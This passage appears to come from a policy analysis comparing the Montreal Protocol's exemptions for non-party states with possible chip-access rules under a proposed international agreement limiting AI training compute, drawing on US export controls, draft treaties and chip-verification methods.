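Money also had a quick effect on countries that had already joined. According to Victor, Mauritania repeatedly failed to report its baseline data, but supplied it within days after the Implementation Committee recommended withdrawing the developing-country status that made it eligible for the fund. He concluded that the Committee's work had improved reporting, but that funding for data projects had improved it even more among developing countries. Mauritania later spent almost two years under the HCFC ban before joining the Beijing Amendment, so it responded much faster to the threat to its funding than to the threat to its trade.

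Cheap substitutes lowered the cost of giving up the chemicals, which is 10 in the example. If that cost falls to 3, a country that complies scores 9 outside the treaty and 8 as a member without the fund. Substitutes therefore make compliance attractive to nearly everyone, but they do not give a country a reason to join instead of asking for an exemption. They may have encouraged joining indirectly, because a government that could give up CFCs cheaply had less to fear from being bound by the treaty, and its exporters had less to lose from enforcing the ban.

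The ban, the fund and the substitutes arrived within a few years of one another, and most countries faced all three at once, so their separate effects cannot be measured precisely. The fund seems to have been decisive in getting large producers such as China and India to join, while the ban seems to have set the deadline for small importers that were slow to ratify an amendment.

### Did exempt countries put off joining?

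Countries with exemptions ratified faster than others in the same position, the opposite of what we would expect if exemptions had weakened the incentive to join. Eleven developed countries were still outside the Beijing Amendment when the concession expired in December 2005. By the end of 2006, three of the four with exemptions had ratified, compared with two of the seven without. Fourteen countries were outside at the start of 2013. By 12 November that year, all six with exemptions had ratified, compared with four of the eight without.

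Overall, nine out of ten exempt countries ratified within the year, compared with six out of fifteen others. The parties gave exemptions to countries that had said they were about to ratify, so the difference does not show that exemptions speed up ratification. Chad ratified the day after its exemption began, so the exemption could hardly have caused it to ratify.

The comparison makes it unlikely that a short exemption tempts a country to abandon a nearly complete ratification. It cannot show what a permanent exemption would do to a country with no plans to join. Colombia came closest to that position, but it had already promised to speed up its ratification. Taiwan could not join, so the lasting exemption it received from the European Community is not evidence about the incentive to join. The parties never exempted a country that could have joined and had decided not to.

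## Chips and compute for states outside an AI agreement

No treaty yet limits the compute a country may use to train AI models, so there are no non-parties to exempt. But many countries already need a foreign government's permission to buy the specialised chips used to train and run these models. Most AI chips are American designs, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China and some other countries.

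### Who can buy American chips in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses American exports, issued its latest rule in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the agency considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. Exporters can still supply American-owned companies in these countries without a licence if they report the shipments.

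The rule also closes a gap in the controls on China. A Chinese company that could not import the chips could still rent them in a data centre abroad, because the agency had held since 2009 that export controls did not cover remote computing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

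The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). NVIDIA's H100, which researchers often use as a yardstick, scores 15,824, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. Data centres that share workloads count as one. The control also applies after the sale, so an operator that bought chips for local customers needs a licence before it takes on a Chinese client of that size. Operators that already had such clients have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

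Some data centres have a standing approval, called validated end-user status. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that, in return, they must keep an inventory of their chips and report to the agency twice a year. Foreign companies that resell American chips remain subject to American law. But the chipmaker is liable for what happens after a resale only if it knew the reseller meant to divert the chips, and it is not allowed to avoid finding out.

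Under Article 4(8) of the Montreal Protocol, the parties decide together whether a non-party complies, whereas the United States decides alone which countries are too risky and can add more. It also warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status in its export system.

An earlier American plan, the AI Diffusion Rule published in January 2025, would have covered the whole world, dividing countries into tiers with different access to chips. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it.

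### What draft AI agreements offer non-parties

For several years, researchers have been drafting agreements to limit AI training. An early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Two later proposals contain more detail on access to chips, and their rules for states outside the agreement differ considerably.

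The stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of such systems.

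Under the draft agreement, parties would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility.

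Under the draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised. Sales of AI chips between parties carry a presumption of approval, while sales to non-parties carry a presumption of denial. The presumption of denial allows some exceptions, but the draft sets no test that a non-party could meet to earn one. Scher and colleagues want access to chips to be a reason to join. They leave non-parties one way to use the chips, renting them in a party's monitored data centres, but suggest that the parties could ban this too.

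In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) describes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that comply with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. A country that failed to comply could be reassessed once it did.

This resembles Article 4(8), because access depends on a finding about the country's conduct. But Belfield also expects the buyer to participate in the agency and sign a verifiable commitment. A country might therefore buy chips without joining the chips agreement, but it could hardly stay outside the whole system.

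Belfield's model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues draw on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and Cold War export controls for their trade rules, and cite the Montreal Protocol as an example of a treaty that led Congress to amend American law. Neither proposal uses the ozone exemption as a model, so applying Article 4(8) to chips is a thought experiment, although the two proposals contain most of the numbers needed for it.

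### The test an outsider would have to meet

The table compares the ozone exemption, as the parties have used it since 2005, with a version for chips based mainly on Scher and colleagues' draft.

| Step | Ozone exemption | Version for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Test | the treaty's limits and its trade ban | limits on training, a ban on resale, and inspections |
| Evidence | yearly tonnages from the government | location, use and security of the chips |
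| Review | a committee of ten parties | a technical body with inspectors |
| Decision | Meeting of the Parties | the United States and China, by consensus |
| Duration | until the next yearly meeting | a year at most, with continuous checks |
| Loss | the ban returns and supplies run down | the ban returns but the chips remain |

The agreement's limits would be easy to apply to an exempt state. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and declare its large clusters, as parties do. It would also have to ban chip sales to other states outside the agreement, just as an exempt state under the Montreal Protocol has to ban sales of ozone-depleting substances to other non-parties.

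Unlike the ozone test, an AI test would have to include inspections, because a promise to stay below 10²⁴ operations is of little use if nobody can check it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, parties accept continuous monitoring of their declared clusters and must open a suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours. American and Chinese inspectors must approve each medium-sized training run in person. A non-party that agreed to all this would be doing most of what a party does.

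A non-party that is exempt from the chip restrictions because it complies with the agreement might be better off than an ordinary party. In Scher and colleagues' draft, only the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, makes decisions, and it can amend the agreement without the other parties' consent. An exempt non-party could refuse new conditions, though it would then lose its access to chips. Joining would not give it a vote or require it to contribute to the regular budget, which the Council's members pay for.

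The ozone exemption was used mainly by countries that had joined the Montreal Protocol but not one of its amendments. If amendments to an AI agreement bind every party at once, no country would be in that position, and the exemption would apply only to countries wholly outside the agreement. Colombia is the only precedent for exempting such a country.

### Evidence that a government cannot simply report

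A government outside an AI agreement could report its chip imports, much as non-parties applying for exemption from the Montreal Protocol's trade bans reported their tonnages of ozone-depleting substances. But the parties to the AI agreement would also need to know where the chips were, what they were computing, and whether anyone could steal the models stored on them.

Location is the easiest of these to check. Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with export records, but they can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers stood in for servers that had already gone to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the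 inspection.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining visits with cheaper checks. An inspector could pick a chip at random and require its owner to send it to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours, a deadline that would be hard to meet if the chip were in another country. Under an AI agreement, owners could send chips to the agreement's own office instead.

Another method is to send a coded message to the chip from a server at a known location and time the reply. The chip signs the reply with a key that identifies it, and a short delay shows that the chip is near the server. Developers have tried a basic version on H100s, and NVIDIA is working on its own version. A network of servers would cost an estimated $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method works only after someone has installed and connected the chip, so it would not detect a theft from a warehouse. An owner can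 also distort the timing by rerouting traffic or using unusually fast connections.

Congress may require some form of location check on exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act, which would require this, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

It is much harder to check what a chip is used for. Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits, return requests and timed replies as highly effective. They give a low rating to comparing the buyer's declared use with its line of business, and a medium rating to auditing how much computing power a cloud company provides to each customer. Neither check would prove that a customer had not trained a prohibited model.

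Scher and colleagues therefore propose more intrusive methods, including installing cameras, measuring power use, and rerunning some of the declared computations to check the results. Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so a data centre with slow connections could offer a chatbot but not train a large new model. If inspectors still could not rule out prohibited uses, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

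Mechanisms built into the chips might eventually do some of this checking. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that they could verify how buyers outside an agreement use their chips, and that this could be one of the technology's first practical applications. A state outside the agreement could then prove its compliance while admitting fewer foreign inspectors to its data centres. But Scher and colleagues think that protection against a capable government would take another two to five years to develop, so an exemption granted today would have to rely on people to do the checking.

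Security is the condition least like the Montreal Protocol's limits on tonnes of chemicals. A state could keep its own training within the limits and still let another country steal a powerful model from one of its data centres. Belfield cites a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, on which level 3 means a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no AI company had reached level 3. If an exemption required a level that the parties' own companies did not meet, states outside the agreement could fairly complain of a double standard.

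Checks would also have to be more frequent. Yearly reporting is enough for chemicals that do their damage over decades, but a large data centre could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations within hours. Scher and colleagues would require parties to update their chip registers every 90 days and accept continuous monitoring between updates. The yearly review could be used only to decide whether to renew an exempt state's status, not as the main check on its behaviour.

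### Who would review the evidence and decide

A committee like the one that reviews ozone data could not inspect data centres. Scher and colleagues would assign inspections to a Coalition Technical Body with its own staff, and Belfield to the International AI Agency.

This would probably take more money and better technology than the American agency that now polices chip exports has. Avellar and Grunewald describe the agency's budget as small and its technology as outdated. The Trump administration asked for $450 million for the agency in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully solve the problem. They propose that the agency accredit private auditors, a system that does not yet exist. An AI agreement could use such auditors for outsiders as well as parties, but the auditors would need protection from the governments whose data centres they were examining.

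Some outsiders would object to who receives the results. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body passes everything it learns to the United States and China. A country that stayed out because it distrusted one of them would have to give that government the location and a detailed inventory of its computing facilities to qualify for an exemption.

The United States and China would also decide whether a country outside the AI agreement gets an exemption. No single country can veto an exemption under the Montreal Protocol, but the AI agreement's Executive Council acts only by consensus, so either government could refuse an exemption to a country friendly with the other, even if the inspectors found nothing wrong. Two governments can decide faster than a conference of nearly 200 parties, but a country outside the agreement could not rely on getting an exemption by complying.

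The parties could reduce this problem by reversing the vote. If the technical body found that a country met the test, the exemption would begin unless both Council members objected. Exemptions would be more predictable, but neither member could on its own block chips it believed were going to a secret project. Scher and colleagues give each a veto because they do not expect the two to trust each other, and neither seems likely to give it up for the sake of outsiders.

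### 100,000 chips and an exemption that lapses

Suppose a state outside the agreement passes the test and receives a one-year exemption. It then imports 100,000 H100s for about $3 billion at 2025 prices and installs them in a data centre that inspectors monitor. At the end of the year, the government refuses to readmit the inspectors. The exemption lapses, and every party stops selling chips to the state.

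An ozone exemption that lapsed in this way would soon have hurt a country that relied on imports, which would have needed more of the chemicals the following year because refrigerators leak and factories use up their supplies. Stockpiling would have been difficult because imports count as consumption. A country that bought several years' supply at once would probably have broken its limit and lost its claim to the exemption.

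The 100,000 chips would keep working. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data-centre chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. At that rate the state would lose about 450 chips a year and still have nearly 98,000 after five years. Older chips may fail more often, but the state would probably keep most of its computing power for as long as it could supply the electricity.

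It could also quickly break the main rule. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in about 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. The table shows how long smaller numbers of chips would take.

| H100s kept after the exemption lapses | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 117 days |
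| 16 | 2 years |

Spreading out the deliveries and inspecting each batch before sending the next would not solve the problem. If the parties delivered 25,000 chips every three months and the state expelled the inspectors after the first batch, it could still reach the limit in about eleven hours.

Belfield is more optimistic about withholding supply. New generations of chips soon overtake older ones, so a country that wants to compete with the leading developers has to keep buying new ones. Belfield cites other researchers' projections that the largest training runs could reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. The 100,000 H100s would take about 64 years to complete one run of that size.

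Both calculations can be right, because the two agreements would have different aims. An old stock of chips matters less every year if the aim is to keep a country from matching the world's most powerful models, but it stays dangerous if the aim is to prevent anyone from training a model above a fixed size. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the old chips would not fall far behind newer ones anyway, since parties would stop designing more efficient AI chips.

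The stock of chips could even become more dangerous, because researchers have been finding ways to train models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years the same chips could train a model that would have needed 27 times as many operations at the start. The parties would ban this research at home, but a state that had expelled its inspectors could continue it.

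### Making a lapse take effect

One remedy is to make the state give up its chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires a withdrawing party to give twelve months' notice and, under supervision, to move its large clusters out of the country or permanently disable them. A non-party could accept the same duty as a condition of its exemption. But it would have to comply just when it had stopped cooperating, and the parties could then enforce the duty only through sanctions or, as a last resort, the sabotage or military action that the draft allows.

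Another option is to build chips that slow down or stop unless they periodically receive a coded approval. If a state's exemption lapsed, it would lose the use of chips it already had, much as a lapsed ozone exemption cuts off the refrigerant for existing equipment. The parties would have to trust the mechanism to withstand tampering by engineers working for a government with physical control of the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly argues that shared export controls are hard to secure against a country that later decides to break an agreement.

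The simplest option is for a country outside the agreement to rent computing power in a party's data centre instead of importing chips. Inspectors would already be monitoring its use there, and the parties could end the rental within a day. Because rentals have to be renewed, they suit a one-year exemption far better than imports do. The new American rule shows that governments can regulate rented computing power separately from chips.

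Many governments would find it unattractive to rent computing power in another country, because the host country could read or interrupt their most sensitive work. An agreement could still offer a country outside it rented computing power first, and allow it to own chips only after several years of clean inspections. Ownership would then depend on more evidence than a single year's compliance, and countries would have less reason to seek the exemption only to build up a stock of chips.

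### Would the exemption help?

Some countries might accept the limits but not join, because they object to being governed by a council of two or need years to get a treaty through parliament. Denying them chips would leave them no reason to follow the rules and strongly encourage them to find another supplier. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Belfield also accepts that controls encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries, but thinks smuggling has been fairly small and a rival industry is still years away. An exemption would bring at least some of these chips under inspection.

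A clause like the Montreal Protocol's would also partly answer a fairness complaint. Belfield expects critics to say that a chips agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, limits a powerful technology to certain countries. Large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent losing access. A published test that any country could pass would be easier to defend than a list of favored countries, if the parties applied the test as written.

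The main argument against exempting compliant non-parties is that Scher and colleagues want chips to be the reward for joining. With an exemption, countries would need other reasons to join, and the draft offers few benefits to those outside the Council. An AI agreement might need its own equivalent of the Multilateral Fund, such as cheap access to computing power for members.

Free riding is another concern. Belfield warns of "compute havens", places whose weak rules would attract AI companies as tax havens attract profits. An exemption could create such havens if its compliance test were easy, but a strict test might help prevent them by showing companies that moving to a non-member would not free them from the rules.

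A mistake could also do far more harm than it did under the ozone treaty. When a country such as Lithuania passed the ozone review and later broke the limits, the harm was limited to some extra tonnes of chemicals. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligent system built anywhere could kill everyone. On that view, no benefit from having more countries comply could justify sending 100,000 chips to a country that might expel inspectors. Someone who expected smaller dangers, such as cyberattacks or a loss of military advantage, could reasonably accept the risk in exchange for better information about where the chips were.

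The two sides may disagree less about rented computing power, because an outsider can use it without acquiring a permanent stock of chips. For chips in an outsider's territory, the argument depends largely on whether the parties could disable them. If they could, a mistaken exemption would be reversible, as it was for ozone. Until they can, the case for allowing imports is much stronger for a country about to ratify than for one with no plans to.

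### Taiwan as the supplier

Taiwan had to persuade other governments to keep trading with it under the ozone treaty. Under an AI agreement, the parties would depend on trade with Taiwan. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the advanced processors used in AI chips, so the parties would cut off most of their own supply if they restricted trade with Taiwan as they would with any other non-party.

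Some governments went on trading CFCs with Taiwan on the reading that it was not a state, and so not a non-party state. That reading would not work under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, which restricts sales to "non-Party States or entities outside a Party State". TSMC's factories in Taiwan would be entities outside a party state whether or not Taiwan was a state. The factories depend on imported equipment, including lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and parties would have to apply a presumption against selling them more of it.

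The draft is also stricter about production than about trade. It requires monitoring new chips from the moment a factory makes them, and would halt production wherever monitoring was impossible. The parties therefore need Taiwan's cooperation even if they find a way to keep buying from it.

Scher and colleagues propose using nuclear inspections in Taiwan as a model. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan has also declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It could make a similar declaration about AI and admit inspectors to its chip factories and data centres.

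This would provide the evidence, but somebody would still have to decide that Taiwan complied. In the European solution for ozone, a body in which China had no seat made that decision. This would not work in a coalition led by the United States and China, because China could veto any decision by the technical body. China might also claim that it had jurisdiction over Taiwan's factories and should declare them itself, which neither Taiwan nor the United States would be likely to accept.

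The difficulty is smaller in Belfield's version. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies, without China, is more likely, and counts Taiwan among the few places that would have to take an active part in a chips agreement. China would have no veto over Taiwan's status in such an agency. But the agreement would not bind China, which has the strongest AI industry outside the United States.

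If China does join, the safest time to settle Taiwan's status is before the agreement takes effect, when each side would have something to gain. China would get access to Taiwanese chips that American controls now deny it, because the draft presumes approval for sales between parties. The United States could make its own membership conditional on a lasting arrangement for Taiwan's factories. The text could refer to a "territory", as European ozone law does, and set out the inspections that Taiwan would accept.

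A yearly exemption would be a poor substitute. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could let Tajikistan's exemption lapse in 2006 without much effect on anyone else. If Taiwan's exemption came up for renewal every year, China could threaten each time to withhold its consent, and the other parties would have to make concessions or risk losing the chips their own AI industries depended on.
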